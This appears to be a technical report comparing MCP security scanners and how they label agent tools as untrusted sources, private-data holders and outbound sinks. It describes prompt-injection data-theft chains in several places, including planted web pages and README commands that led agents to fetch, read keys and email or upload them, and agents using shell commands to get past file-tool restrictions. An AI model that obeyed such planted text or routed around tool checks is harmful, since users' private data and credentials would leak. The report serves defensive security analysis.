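Stealing data through prompt injection requires tools that can bring in untrusted content, read private data and send data out. Snyk's Agent Scan has a published rule that requires all three capabilities, but the rules of mcp-audit, munio and MCTS mostly look for only two, such as reading files and sending data out. Some scanners check one server at a time and others check everything the agent can call, so they can give different results for the same tools.

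### How Agent Scan gets its labels

Agent Scan begins by looking for the configuration files of 14 host programs. Snyk publishes a table of what it can find. As of November 2026, Agent Scan didn't look for the MCP servers of the agents OpenClaw and Amp, and it skipped servers bundled in Claude Desktop extensions. For Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, it read the user's settings but not those of individual projects. The scan can miss a toxic flow this way, because a missing server may hold the only sink.

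By default, Agent Scan waits up to ten seconds for a server to list its tools. After removing passwords and other secrets, it sends Snyk the tool names and descriptions, the server configurations, details of the host program and the text of any skills, which are instruction files that tell an agent how to do a task. The scanner doesn't record the results of real tool calls, so Snyk has to label a tool largely by what its maker wrote about it.

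The client for Snyk's scanner is open source, so anyone can check how it finds servers and what it sends, but the labelling is mostly closed. When GearScope, a site that reviews agent tools, tested version 0.5.4 in May 2026, the scan command stopped because the reviewers had no Snyk token. They found no way to run the analysis locally and could use only the inspect command, which lists tools and skills without judging them. Snyk mentions some local checks, but the main analysis runs on its servers, so Snyk could change how it labels a tool without releasing a new client.

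This also makes the labels hard to study from outside. Snyk treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible, so a researcher who wants to run thousands of tools through it and count the mistakes has to arrange separate access with the company.

### From flow codes to risk scores

The clearest published rules are the two toxic-flow codes in the reference that Invariant Labs wrote for MCP-scan:

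- TF001, the data-leak flow, requires all three roles. Writing to a public repository counts as a sink, so the GitHub attack fits the definition.
- TF002, the destructive flow, requires an untrusted source and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.

The same reference has codes for dangers in a single tool or skill. For example, E001 means a tool's description contains a prompt injection, and W003 means a description has changed since an earlier scan.

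Snyk has since changed this scheme twice. By version 0.5.4, Agent Scan reported toxic flows under six warning codes, W015 to W020. Snyk's demonstration command at the time also included the option --full-toxic-flows, which was not in the README's list of options. By November 2026, Snyk had removed the option from the demonstration too.

Version 0.6 replaced the issue codes with scored risk indicators, and Snyk plans to retire the 0.5 line. The new indicators cover threats such as prompt injection, exposure to untrusted or private data, and destructive capabilities. Snyk warns that their names and scores may change between releases, so companies may have to rewrite automatic checks that rely on them.

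Snyk also sells companies a platform called Evo, which scores servers in a similar way. According to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, Evo scores each MCP server from 0 to 1,000 on five indexes: manipulative wording, prompt injection in a tool description, untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities. By default, Evo raises an issue when any index reaches 600.

None of the five indexes measures whether a server can send data out, and each issue concerns a single server or skill. In 2025 Snyk Labs had described a scanner that scored sequences of tools, which scores for separate servers can't replace. For example, a mail server that can only read the inbox would get the same scores for untrusted content and private data as one that can also send mail, although the first can't leak anything without another tool. Snyk may have left out the ability to send data because so many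 agents already have it, through a built-in terminal or web access, for instance. If every agent has it, the untrusted-content and private-data scores are enough to show the danger, but someone still has to combine them across servers.

Evo also gives each server an overall score, which includes its popularity and who maintains it. Like MCPhound's trust tiers, the score reveals little about toxic flows.

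### mcp-audit's seven pairs

The scanner *mcp-audit* tags each server, rather than each tool, with what it can do, such as reading files or sending data over the network. It then checks pairs of servers against its published list of seven combinations, each with a severity.

| Code | Combination | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| TOXIC-001 | File reading and outbound network | High |
| TOXIC-002 | File reading and email | High |
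| TOXIC-003 | Secret store and outbound network | Critical |
| TOXIC-004 | File reading and shell commands | High |
| TOXIC-005 | Database and outbound network | High |
| TOXIC-006 | Shell commands and outbound network | Critical |
| TOXIC-007 | Git repository and outbound network | Medium |

A single server with both abilities also triggers a warning, so this scanner isn't restricted to attacks that cross servers.

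None of mcp-audit's seven combinations requires an untrusted source. Five pair access to private data with a way to send it out, and the other two involve a shell, which can read files and usually also send them. In effect, the rules are based on the assumption that an attacker's text will reach the agent somehow. This is often fair, because a tool that fetches web pages is both a source and a sink, and a file reader may open a document that a stranger wrote.

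A complete rule that checks only for a private-data holder and a sink warns about every agent that a three-role rule would, because an agent with all three roles also has those two. It also warns about agents with no untrusted source. Some of these extra warnings are useful because they cover accidental leaks, while others concern agents that never read a stranger's text. Two-role scanners can still miss thefts if their lists of private-data holders and sinks are incomplete, and mcp-audit's list has no entry for reading email.

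If the user tells mcp-audit to connect to the servers, it fetches the live tool definitions and checks them for poisoned descriptions. Its developers don't say that it uses those definitions to correct the capability tags.

The hitting set that mcp-audit recommends removing also consists of whole servers, so a user may lose several harmless tools along with the dangerous one.

### munio and MCTS

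The scanner munio scans one server at a time. munio's *Scan Layers* describes eight layers of analysis, most of which look for problems in individual tools, such as an argument that accepts any file path. The fifth layer looks for toxic flows. It sorts the server's tools into 17 capability categories, builds a graph of how data could move between them, and checks the graph against 16 flow rules and a list of 26 dangerous combinations.

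Each published flow rule connects a starting capability to an ending one. For example, one rule connects read_file to send_email, and munio warns that files could leave by email. Like mcp-audit's pairs, this rule doesn't require an untrusted source.

Three of the rules concern safety controls, which the other scanners' toxic-flow rules don't mention. These controls include the host's approval prompts and its sandbox, the closed environment that limits what the agent's code can touch. The rules cover:

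- untrusted content followed by a change to safety controls (critical)
- a change to safety controls followed by running code (critical)
- reading credentials followed by a change to safety controls (high)

The rule about untrusted content resembles TF002 because an attacker's text plus one powerful tool is enough to trigger it. It also addresses a weakness in any defence that relies on approval, since an agent that can turn off its own approval prompts may do so on an attacker's instructions.

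MCTS (Model Context Threat Scanner) starts from the source code of MCP servers. According to *MCTS*, it reads Python and TypeScript files, collects their tools and searches a graph of the tools' capabilities breadth-first, as MCPhound does. It looks for chains such as a data read followed by exfiltration or code execution. On the deliberately vulnerable server that comes with it, MCTS reports a critical chain from reading to exfiltration. It also gives a critical warning for a tool named delete_all_users, which is dangerous on its own.

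When a project has many files, MCTS merges their tools into one report, so the chain can include tools from different files. A separate option, also called --full-toxic-flows, checks for flows between servers, which MCTS reports under Snyk's codes W015 to W020. The package is called mcp-mcts, and its makers describe it as alpha software.

The table compares the four scanners' toxic-flow checks. For Agent Scan, the roles come from the TF001 and TF002 codes, because these have full public definitions.

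| | Agent Scan | mcp-audit | munio | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Host settings, and tool lists from running servers | Host settings, and live tool lists on request | One server's tool definitions | Server source code, and running servers on request |
| What gets a label | Each tool | Each server | Each tool | Each tool |
| Roles required | Three for theft, two for destruction | Two | Two | Two for its named chains |
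| Servers considered together | Several | One or two | One | One project, or several with an option |
| Where the analysis runs | Mostly on Snyk's servers | On the user's machine | On the user's machine | On the user's machine, with optional cloud checks |
| Output | Text or JSON, with codes before version 0.6 and risk scores since | Text, JSON, SARIF, a web dashboard or a feed for a vulnerability-management product | Findings with severity and confidence, also as SARIF | Text, JSON, SARIF or a web report |

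SARIF is a standard file format for the results of code scanners. GitHub can display SARIF results next to a project's other security warnings, which matters to teams that already triage warnings there.

### The eight tools under four sets of rules

The eight-tool agent has four minimal dangerous combinations. To apply the scanners' rules, we also need to know which tools share a server. We assume that read_inbox and send_mail belong to a mail server, read_file and write_file to a file server, and calculator and get_time to a utility server, while fetch and the bug tracker's search_issues each have their own server. We also assume that every scanner labels the tools correctly within its categories.

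| Dangerous combination | Agent Scan | mcp-audit | munio | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch and read_inbox | TF001 | None | None | Possible with the cross-server option |
| fetch and read_file | TF001 | TOXIC-001 | None | Possible with the cross-server option |
| read_inbox and send_mail | TF001 | None | Possible | Possible |
| search_issues, read_file and send_mail | TF001 | TOXIC-002 | None | Possible with the cross-server option |

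TF001 covers every combination because it is defined only in terms of roles. Agent Scan should also report TF002, since a planted web page could make the agent overwrite files with write_file. None of the published pairs in mcp-audit involve writing files.

The "possible" entries for the mail server depend on whether munio and MCTS treat reading email as reading sensitive data. The munio documentation names seven of its 17 categories, and those seven cover reading files and credentials but not mail.

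munio finds none of the other three combinations because each crosses from one server to another. If one company offered all eight tools in a single server, the rule that links read_file to send_email would apply. The attack would be exactly the same in both cases. munio's approach suits a developer who is checking a server before publishing it. It doesn't suit a user who wants to know whether the servers on a laptop are safe together.

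Following mcp-audit's advice would leave the agent open to data theft. Both of its warnings involve the file server, so the smallest set of servers that breaks every path it found is the file server alone. After the user removes it, losing both read_file and write_file, none of the seven pairs matches and the toxic-flow check comes back clean. But an attacker can still use a planted web page to tell the agent to read the inbox and put its contents into a web address for fetch to load. TF001 would still apply to the remaining tools.

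The results are reversed for an agent with only read_file and send_mail. TOXIC-002 applies, at high severity. TF001 doesn't apply as long as the files come only from the user, because nothing brings in a stranger's text. If the user sometimes saves email attachments to the same folder, read_file becomes an untrusted source and TOXIC-002's two-role warning is correct.

### Scanning can run the attacker's code

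Until April 2026, Agent Scan ran the commands in a configuration file without asking. For *Execute First, Ask Never*, Jonathan Santilli, a former Snyk employee, wrote a configuration file whose "server" was really a command that sent the computer's name, the user's name and the current folder to a web address. When he scanned the file with version 0.4.3, the scanner ran the command, hid its output by default, and reported only that it couldn't start the server. An attacker could have stolen the user's private keys the same way.

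Santilli also ran the scanner without giving it a file. It found his Cursor settings, started the servers listed in them and contacted Snyk's analysis service, again without prompting him.

Santilli reported the problem on 28 February 2026. Snyk reproduced it in April but closed the report as an accepted risk, with a $100 reward, because its older command-line scanner also runs code from the projects it examines. Santilli objected that the older scanner runs build tools as a side effect, while people use Agent Scan to decide whether a configuration is safe to run. Snyk reopened the report the next day and promised a consent prompt, visible server output and clearer documentation.

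Santilli's objection is strongest for files that came from someone else. Scanning servers that Cursor already starts every day runs nothing new. But if the file came with a project the user has just downloaded, the scan may be the first thing to run its commands, so scanning the file as a precaution could trigger the attack.

Agent Scan's consent prompt now covers remote servers as well as local ones. The scanner also blocks requests to the addresses where cloud computers can get their credentials, although Snyk acknowledges that an attacker could bypass this by changing where a web address points between the check and the connection. However, background scans contact remote servers without asking, and Snyk's example for automated builds uses the option that starts every local server without consent.

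According to Santilli, almost every MCP security tool he has looked at has some form of this problem. At least two scanners avoid it by default. The mcp-audit scanner connects to a server only if the user asks, and MCTS reads source code. To probe a running server, an MCTS user must add a second option, `--i-understand-live-risk`. Evo avoids starting local servers by looking them up in a catalogue of servers that Snyk has already assessed. If a server isn't in the catalogue, Evo gives it no score and marks it "Discovery only", so the absence of issues for that server isn't a clean result.

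## How accurately can tools be labelled from their descriptions?

The comparison of scanners assumed correct labels, but a scanner has little information for assigning them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's maker can add a title, icons, an output schema and annotations to the usual name, description and argument schema. Annotations are short declarations about how the tool behaves. A person, a keyword filter or a language model can identify the tool's roles from this material, or a scanner can accept what the server declares.

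Precision is the share of a method's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true labels that it finds. Low precision causes needless warnings, and low recall makes the analysis miss real toxic flows.

### Labelling by hand

*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's scheme for labelling tools. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical action, and an agent should avoid mixing the two colours. Kellogg put about 200 tools in a spreadsheet, had a language model fill in the colours, and spent his own effort on defining the colours.

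The labels need careful definitions, because two people can label the same tool differently without either making a mistake. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a tool such as send_mail is arguably not destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), which examines how servers and hosts ask for approval, uses a coding guide that counts sending and publishing as destructive because both are hard to undo.

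One user can label their tools by hand quickly, but labelling a whole directory of servers this way is slow. The three reviewers who checked labels for Zhao and colleagues spent an average of 21 seconds per tool. At that rate, the eight-tool agent would take about three minutes. The reviewers spent about ten seconds on a simple tool such as read_file and nearly a minute on one that searches several services at once. Their agreement was good but not perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

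### Labelling by keyword

Keyword rules are cheap and can run on the user's own machine. Their weakness is that tool makers don't all use the same words. Joe Munene, a software engineer in Nairobi, wrote a keyword scanner for MCP servers named ghostprobe and then published the mistakes it made on the official ones. Munene, in *I built a red-team scanner for MCP servers*, describes three:

- ghostprobe labelled read_text_file as a tool that runs code, because its rule looked for the word "system" and the description contained "file system".
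- It labelled a tool on the "sequential thinking" server as a private-data holder, because the tool keeps a "history" of the model's thoughts.
- It found no sink on the GitHub server, because it was looking for verbs like "send" and GitHub's tools create issues, post comments and push files.

The third mistake was the most serious. ghostprobe correctly found that the server could read private code and strangers' issues, but it found no sink, so it gave no warning about the server in the best-known toxic flow. Munene corrected this by counting writes to any shared remote service, but not writes to local files, as ways of sending data out.

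The other two corrections made the rules stricter. The rule for running code now requires an execution verb with an object, and Munene dropped "history" altogether. As a result, ghostprobe needs some other word to recognise search_history, which Zhao and colleagues give as a typical private-data holder. The corrected GitHub report lists push_files among the tools that supply private data, although Munene's own account treats pushing to a repository as a way for data to leave. The mistake does no harm there, because the server has other tools that do read private files.

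Munene's corrections show how keyword rules fail but don't give a failure rate. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports a test of mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that searches Python code and tool descriptions for the keywords and patterns in a rulebook. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools built around 45 real servers, the scanner flagged 367 of the 491 samples, or 74.7 per cent. The other 124 had no explicit indicator of a capability in their metadata.

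Huang and colleagues also report a 100 per cent detection rate, but only for samples in which indicators are present. That result is nearly circular, because the scanner works by searching for such indicators, so the 74.7 per cent figure is more useful. But it doesn't measure the accuracy of role labels, because a sample counted as detected if any rule matched. Every sample in MCPTox is an attack, so the test also can't show how often the scanner flags harmless tools. The scanner rated 92.3 per cent of its results low risk, with an average score of about 10 out of 100, so a user who looked only at the serious findings would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

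A smaller test used nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The keyword search flagged both Python servers and none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language it doesn't yet support. When the scanner ran the servers in a sandbox and monitored their behavior, it flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, for flaws as different as outdated packages and planted instructions. The monitor was probably reacting more to something those servers have in common, such as the way they start, than to the flaws.

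### Labelling by language model

A language model can recognise that a GitHub tool sends data even if its description doesn't use the word "send". Zhao and colleagues used a language model in MCP-SEC, their system for labelling public MCP servers on a large scale. They collected 1,360 servers from two directories and an open-source list, keeping only those that a single command can install and run. These servers offered 12,230 tools.

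The model received all of one server's tools together, so it could interpret each in the context of the others. It was prompted to infer each tool's purpose from its description and arguments before assigning any roles. For example, if a tool takes a web address and returns arbitrary text, the model should consider whether the tool is an untrusted source. If a tool reads a file and uploads it, the model should consider two roles. For every tool, the model returned the original description, its own summary, its reasoning and the labels.

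The three reviewers then spent 71 hours going through the results and settled disagreements by majority vote. Zhao and colleagues treated the reviewers' decisions as correct and compared the model's labels with them.

| Role | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted source | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Private-data holder | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Outbound sink | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| Overall | 85.5% | 98.0% |

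The model rarely misses a role but often adds one that a tool doesn't have. Nearly one in five of its sink labels was wrong. For a security scanner, adding false roles is better than missing real ones, since a user can dismiss a false warning but can't act on one that never appears.

The figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, though. The reviewers worked mainly from the model's summary, reasoning and proposed answer, with the original description for reference. To record a miss, a reviewer had to notice a role that the model hadn't suggested, and reviewers spent an average of 21 seconds on each tool. The recall figures in particular measure how often reviewers agreed with the model after reading its reasoning.

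The published results also contain at least one mistake. The table of servers with the most risky tools lists a Hacker News server with nine sinks and no untrusted sources. According to the accompanying text, the same server has a high density of ingestion tools, as one would expect for a discussion site where anyone can post.

Unlike keyword rules, a labelling model might obey instructions that a tool's author has put in its description. Under the coding guide in *When Neither Side Confirms*, coders must treat the code they read as untrusted data and ignore any instructions in it. The same precaution makes sense for tool descriptions.

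### From 5,666 tools to 1,062

MCP-SEC's analysis of descriptions flagged 5,666 tools, 46 per cent of the total, as having at least one role. Zhao and colleagues then tried to confirm each label by running the tool. They connected the servers to Cursor, and a program simulating a keyboard and mouse submitted one request per suspected role, naming the tool to call. Where they could, they planted markers, such as a fake secret in a file, that would show up if the tool worked as expected. A language model judged the resulting chat logs. The reviewers spent another 143 hours checking its verdicts and confirmed 1,062 tools, fewer than one in five of those flagged.

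If 14.5 per cent of the flagged tools had wrong labels, as the precision figures suggest, that would account for roughly 800 of the 4,604 tools that dropped out. Most of the others must have failed for different reasons, so the dropouts don't mean that four out of five labels were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues describe several obstacles to running the servers in tests. About 30 per cent needed access tokens from services where registration was difficult, for instance because it required a credit card or a company account. Others depended on databases, desktop programs or computer clusters that were costly to set up at scale, and some didn't run reliably even when set up correctly. A payroll tool that fails the researchers' test because they have no account will still work for an employee who has both an account and data worth stealing.

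The figure of 1,062 is a minimum because it counts only the tools that outsiders could get to work and confirm. For someone scanning their own working tools, the labels from descriptions are probably the better guide. The test also shows only that a tool can do something when the user asks for the tool by name, not whether an attacker can make the model use it.

The confirmed tools include 487 untrusted sources, 406 private-data holders and 190 sinks, with 19 tools in more than one group. There may be fewer sinks partly because they were the hardest to test, since sending a message usually requires an account. Confirmed tools appeared on 370 servers, or 27 per cent, but only two servers had tools from all three groups. Most of the danger that Zhao and colleagues found therefore comes from connecting several servers to one agent.

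### Do correct labels predict a successful theft?

Zhao and colleagues next built ten chains of three tools each, favouring popular servers. For nine chains they combined tools at random across servers, and for the tenth they used tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. They planted instructions in a page or message, then asked Cursor to fetch it, using Cursor's default model and automatic approval of tool calls. They ran ten trials per chain.

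Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but the attack worked in only 36 of the 100 trials. The best chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked required the model to scrape a web page, read items from a project planner and leak them as the name of a folder in a music collection. All three tools were labelled correctly, but the last step was so odd that the model never took it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attack works better when the tools have related purposes.

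A further test used the fetch, read_file and send_mail chain and varied the model, the host and the wording of the planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. The attack succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 against DeepSeek R1. It succeeded 12 times against GPT-4.1, nine of them in one host, Codex. The tools and their labels were identical throughout, but the success rate ranged from zero to 75 per cent across the models. These are 2025 models, and newer ones resist better.

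### How label errors compound

A warning about a triple depends on three labels, and any of them may be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that a flagged triple has all three right is the product of the three precisions:

0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811 ≈ 0.60

About 40 per cent of flagged triples would therefore contain at least one wrong label, even though each label is right more than 80 per cent of the time. Recall falls much less. The chance that the model finds all three labels of a real triple is 0.992 × 0.958 × 0.996, or about 95 per cent.

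The 60 per cent applies to a single triple. A warning about a whole agent is right if any of its triples is real, so extra tools make it more reliable. Suppose the model has given the eight-tool agent its three source labels, two private-data labels and two sink labels, each with the precision above. The warning is justified if at least one label of each kind is right:

(1 − 0.135³) × (1 − 0.146²) × (1 − 0.189²) ≈ 0.94

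This figure depends heavily on labelling errors being independent. MCP-SEC's model reads all of a server's tools together, so if it misunderstands the server, it may mislabel several tools at once. In the extreme case, where all the labels for a role are right or wrong together, the figure falls back to 60 per cent however many tools there are. Keyword rules also make shared errors easily. ghostprobe missed all of GitHub's sinks for a single reason, so it didn't help that the server had several.

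Missed labels matter most when the user acts on the warning. The smallest fix for the eight-tool agent is to disconnect either both sinks or both private-data holders. Based on the recall figures, the chance that the scanner has missed at least one of the two is about 0.8 per cent for the sinks (1 − 0.996²) and about 8 per cent for the private-data holders (1 − 0.958²). Disconnecting the sinks is therefore less likely to leave a route open.

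### The server's own declaration

A server could spare everyone this guesswork by declaring what its tools do. Since March 2025, MCP has had a small vocabulary for this, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers reviewed a year later. Apart from a display title, it consists of four yes-or-no hints:

- readOnlyHint means that the tool doesn't modify its environment. The default is false.
- destructiveHint means that the tool's changes may destroy something and not just add to it. The default is true.
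- idempotentHint means that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. The default is false.
- openWorldHint means that the tool deals with outside entities, such as the web. The default is true.

None of these corresponds to one of the three roles. Here are the values an honest maker might reasonably choose for the eight-tool agent:

| Tool | readOnlyHint | openWorldHint | Actual roles |
|---|---|---|---|
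| fetch | true | true | Source, sink |
| search_issues | true | true | Source |
| read_inbox | true | true | Source, private data |
| read_file | true | false | Private data |
| calculator | true | false | None |
| get_time | true | false | None |
| send_mail | false | true | Sink |
| write_file | false | false | None |

The hints don't distinguish read_file from the calculator, because none of them marks private data. They also have the same values for fetch, search_issues and read_inbox, although each of those tools has a different set of roles. The "read-only" label is accurate for fetch, which changes nothing, but its requests can still carry data to an attacker.

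Many tool makers don't set the hints anyway. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026) collected the annotations on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry. About 26 per cent had none of the four hints. That share rises to 47 per cent without one publisher, which accounted for 45 per cent of the tools and filled in every field on all of them. A scanner that applied the cautious defaults would have to treat every tool without hints as both a possible source and a possible sink.

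A completed field also doesn't mean that anyone thought about it. The most common combination of values covers 40 per cent of all the tools, but only 7 per cent when the dominant publisher is excluded, which suggests that this publisher used a template. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so they can't tell how many of the hints are true. They also left out servers that run only on the user's machine, where tools like read_file are often found.

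Even with a perfect vocabulary, a client couldn't be sure that a server's labels were true. A server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client choose how much weight to give it.

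The same people write the descriptions, so the same objection applies, though less strongly. A maker can't falsify a description completely, because the model uses it to decide when to call the tool, and a badly described tool goes unused. But the maker can leave something out without reducing the tool's use.

A scanner can still safely use `openWorldHint: true` to add a possible role to a tool, because a server's author has little reason to exaggerate the tool's dangers. It shouldn't use `openWorldHint: false` to remove a role that the description suggests, unless the user trusts the server for some other reason.

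### Proposals for better labels

By March 2026 there were five relevant proposals to extend the vocabulary, including secretHint and unsafeOutputHint. The most ambitious, SEP-1913, comes from staff at GitHub and OpenAI. It would add trust and sensitivity labels to both tools and the results of calls, with rules for carrying the labels through a session. A draft Python library by kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, would let servers declare what kind of sensitive data a tool handles, such as health records or credentials, and where its inputs and outputs go. These declarations come much closer to the three roles than the existing hints do.

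At present, a tool that does several things, such as a manage_files tool that can read or delete, has to be labelled destructive even when the agent is only reading. Another proposal, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), would have the client send the intended arguments first and receive labels for that particular call.

Neither SEP is part of the Model Context Protocol standard yet. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, written in April 2026 for a group considering the proposals together, lists both as drafts, and neither was on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals in late November. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027. Under the release timetable the maintainers announced in November, proposals normally have to be final two and a half months earlier, in mid-January. Even if both proposals are accepted, servers will still be labelling their own tools.

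### What a description leaves out

Some of the facts that determine a tool's roles aren't in its description at all, so even a patient expert couldn't find them there.

A tool's description may omit facts needed to label it, such as who can write the content that the tool returns. The description of search_issues may be the same whether the tracker is open to the public or only to six colleagues, but only the public tracker can return text written by strangers. The description may also omit what the tool can reach, which for a file reader depends on the user's settings. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs.

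Users can often answer these questions in a few seconds, so it makes sense for a scanner to let them correct its labels. But users can't see what a tool's code does beyond what the description says. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers explicitly disclose external data flows and any changes a tool makes, and that clients check descriptions for consistency before exposing a tool to the model. Until developers and clients do this, a search tool that also copies each query to an analytics company can look the same in the tool list as one that doesn't, and Zhao and colleagues' reviewers would have given both the same labels.

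## What happens when one tool plays all three roles?

In the eight-tool agent, every theft needed at least two tools. But some tools can make a theft possible on their own, because each one can bring in a stranger's text, read private data and send that data out.

### A shell, a browser and a mailbox

The clearest example is a shell tool, which runs whatever command the model writes as if the user had typed it. Zhao and colleagues show how an attacker could use one, called execute-command, at every stage of a theft. The agent runs `curl`, a standard download program, to fetch a public document that contains planted instructions. It then runs `cat` to print mcp.json, which often holds access keys, and `curl` again to upload the keys to the attacker. The last two steps fit in a single command, so the whole theft can take only two calls.

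The planted text can also come from a project's own files. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent that needs a shell to search code and run tests. An attacker writes suggested commands into a project's README file, and the agent runs them while analyzing the project. Every command can read the access keys stored in the agent's environment variables (settings that a computer passes to each program it starts), and the attacker's commands can send those keys to the attacker. In a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, an agent acted on instructions planted in a project's files in nine out of ten runs.

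A browser that the agent controls plays the same three roles if the user is logged in to anything private. It can load pages that strangers wrote, open the user's webmail without a password, and type what it finds there into a form on another site. The tool's description doesn't show whether the browser is logged in, and a fresh browser gains access to private data as soon as the user signs in to an account.

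An email account also has all three roles, though its server usually spreads them over several tools. In the example agent, read_inbox is a source and a private-data holder, and send_mail is the sink. If the server's maker merged them into one manage_mail tool, with an argument to select reading or sending, that tool would have all three roles and the attack would be the same. Zhao and colleagues tried such an attack on a Microsoft 365 account. In three of ten trials, the agent opened an email containing planted instructions, listed older messages and sent them out.

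### The weaker case of a web fetch

A tool that only fetches web pages is both a source and a sink, since the address it requests can carry data out. But Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker can't make such a tool read the files on the user's computer.

On its own, the tool can leak only what is already in the conversation, but that may include sensitive data, such as a contract the user pasted in. A scanner that labels only tools would miss this, because the private data came from the user and not from a private-data holder. If the tool runs inside a company's network, it may also be able to load internal pages, which would give it all three roles.

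### Two tools out of 1,062

Of the 1,062 tools whose roles Zhao and colleagues confirmed by running them, only 19 had more than one role.

| Confirmed roles | Tools |
|---|---|
| Untrusted source only | 472 |
| Private-data holder only | 391 |
| Outbound sink only | 180 |
| Source and private-data holder | 9 |
| Private-data holder and sink | 4 |
| Source and sink | 4 |
| All three | 2 |

Two seems very low when coding agents routinely have a shell. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines five widely used agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All five can run shell commands, although AutoGPT offers this only partly or not by default.

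The main explanation is probably that these shells come with the host, while Zhao and colleagues counted only tools from public MCP servers. A programmer whose agent already has a terminal has little reason to install a server that provides another. Willison (2025) wrote in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer used MCP at all with coding agents because he found command-line programs more effective.

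The testing method also lowered the count, because each tool was tested only for the roles its description had suggested. If the labelling model marked a command runner only as a private-data holder, nobody tested whether it could download a page or upload a file. The results suggest that this happened often. Of the 71 servers in the command-execution category, 18 had a confirmed private-data holder and 10 had a source, but only 4 had a sink. DesktopCommander, a popular server in this category, had ten confirmed private-data holders and no sources or sinks. Only two servers in the study had all three roles, and one was the Microsoft 365 server, so at most one command-execution server could have had a confirmed three-role tool.

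The counts of sources and sinks look low for similar reasons. A tool that reads an inbox is normally both a private-data holder and a source, but nine email and messaging servers had a confirmed private-data holder and only three had a source. The web-scraping server Bright Data had 18 sources and no sinks, although a tool that loads any web address can send data out in the address itself.

Counting each tool once also ignores how many people use it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies 177,436 published MCP tools. General-purpose tools, which give access to an unrestricted environment such as the web or a whole computer, made up 14.3 per cent of the tools but 45.4 per cent of downloads. Their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. These figures are only a rough guide to three-role tools,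 because the category includes plain web search and human checkers agreed with the automatic labels only 72 per cent of the time. They also leave out the shells built into hosts.

### A warning for every configuration

Adding a shell tool, run_shell, to the eight-tool agent gives it four sources, three private-data holders and three sinks, and raises the number of triples from 12 to 36. One of these is (run_shell, run_shell, run_shell), which meets the TF001 definition on its own. Every agent with run_shell therefore gets a warning, whatever other tools it has. The warning is correct, but the only information it adds is that the agent has a shell, which the user of a coding agent already knows.

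The repair advice also becomes less useful. The smallest fix now means disconnecting three tools, and every possible fix includes disconnecting run_shell. If the user disconnects the other eight tools and keeps the shell, the theft is still possible.

Splitting the tools between separate servers or agents doesn't remove the path either, because an attacker can do everything through whichever agent has the shell. A rule that blocks sinks after the agent has read something private also doesn't remove it. Any command might have read a private file, so the host would have to block the shell after its first use.

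A shell can also undo restrictions on other tools. In tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that each tool does its own access checks, so when the file tool blocks a write, the agent can make it with a shell command. MCPhound's suggested fix of restricting the file server to the project folder would fail in the same way, because `cat` can still read the rest of the disk unless something else confines the shell.

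Scanner developers therefore have to decide whether to include the host's built-in tools. If they leave them out, the scanner can miss a shell, but including them gives nearly every coding agent the same warning, which users may learn to ignore.

### Narrowing the tool

The user can get rid of the path by removing the shell, but a coding agent is much less useful without one. They can instead restrict the shell so that it loses at least one of its three roles.

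A developer can split the shell into several tools that each do one job, such as running a project's tests or searching its files. A scanner can label these separately, and the user can leave out the ones that complete a path. For email, this means having separate tools for reading and sending, and giving no agent both. The agent must also lose access to the shell, because it may keep using it when a narrower tool would do. Goel's agent had both file tools and a shell, and in four out of ten runs it used the shell for a job that needed only the file tools.

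Splitting a shell into narrow tools for safety may make an agent weaker and more expensive. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same office tasks with different sets of tools. In a simulated software company, the models scored 69.4 and 67.1 per cent with only a shell, but 44.9 and 45.3 per cent with a catalogue of 60 narrow tools. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, they scored 5 to 7 points higher with the shell. They also used 19 to 72 per cent fewer tokens with the shell.

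Limiting network access lets an agent keep its shell but removes the shell's role as a sink. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes the description of a shell tool that has no internet access but can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror (a copy of the public collections). This shell can read private files and text written by strangers, but it has no obvious way to send anything out. A gap would remain if the mirror passed on requests for packages it didn't have, since a made-up package name could carry data. The environment that runs the commands also has to enforce the limit, because the tool's description can't block anything. A scanner that reads only the description can't check whether the limit is in place.

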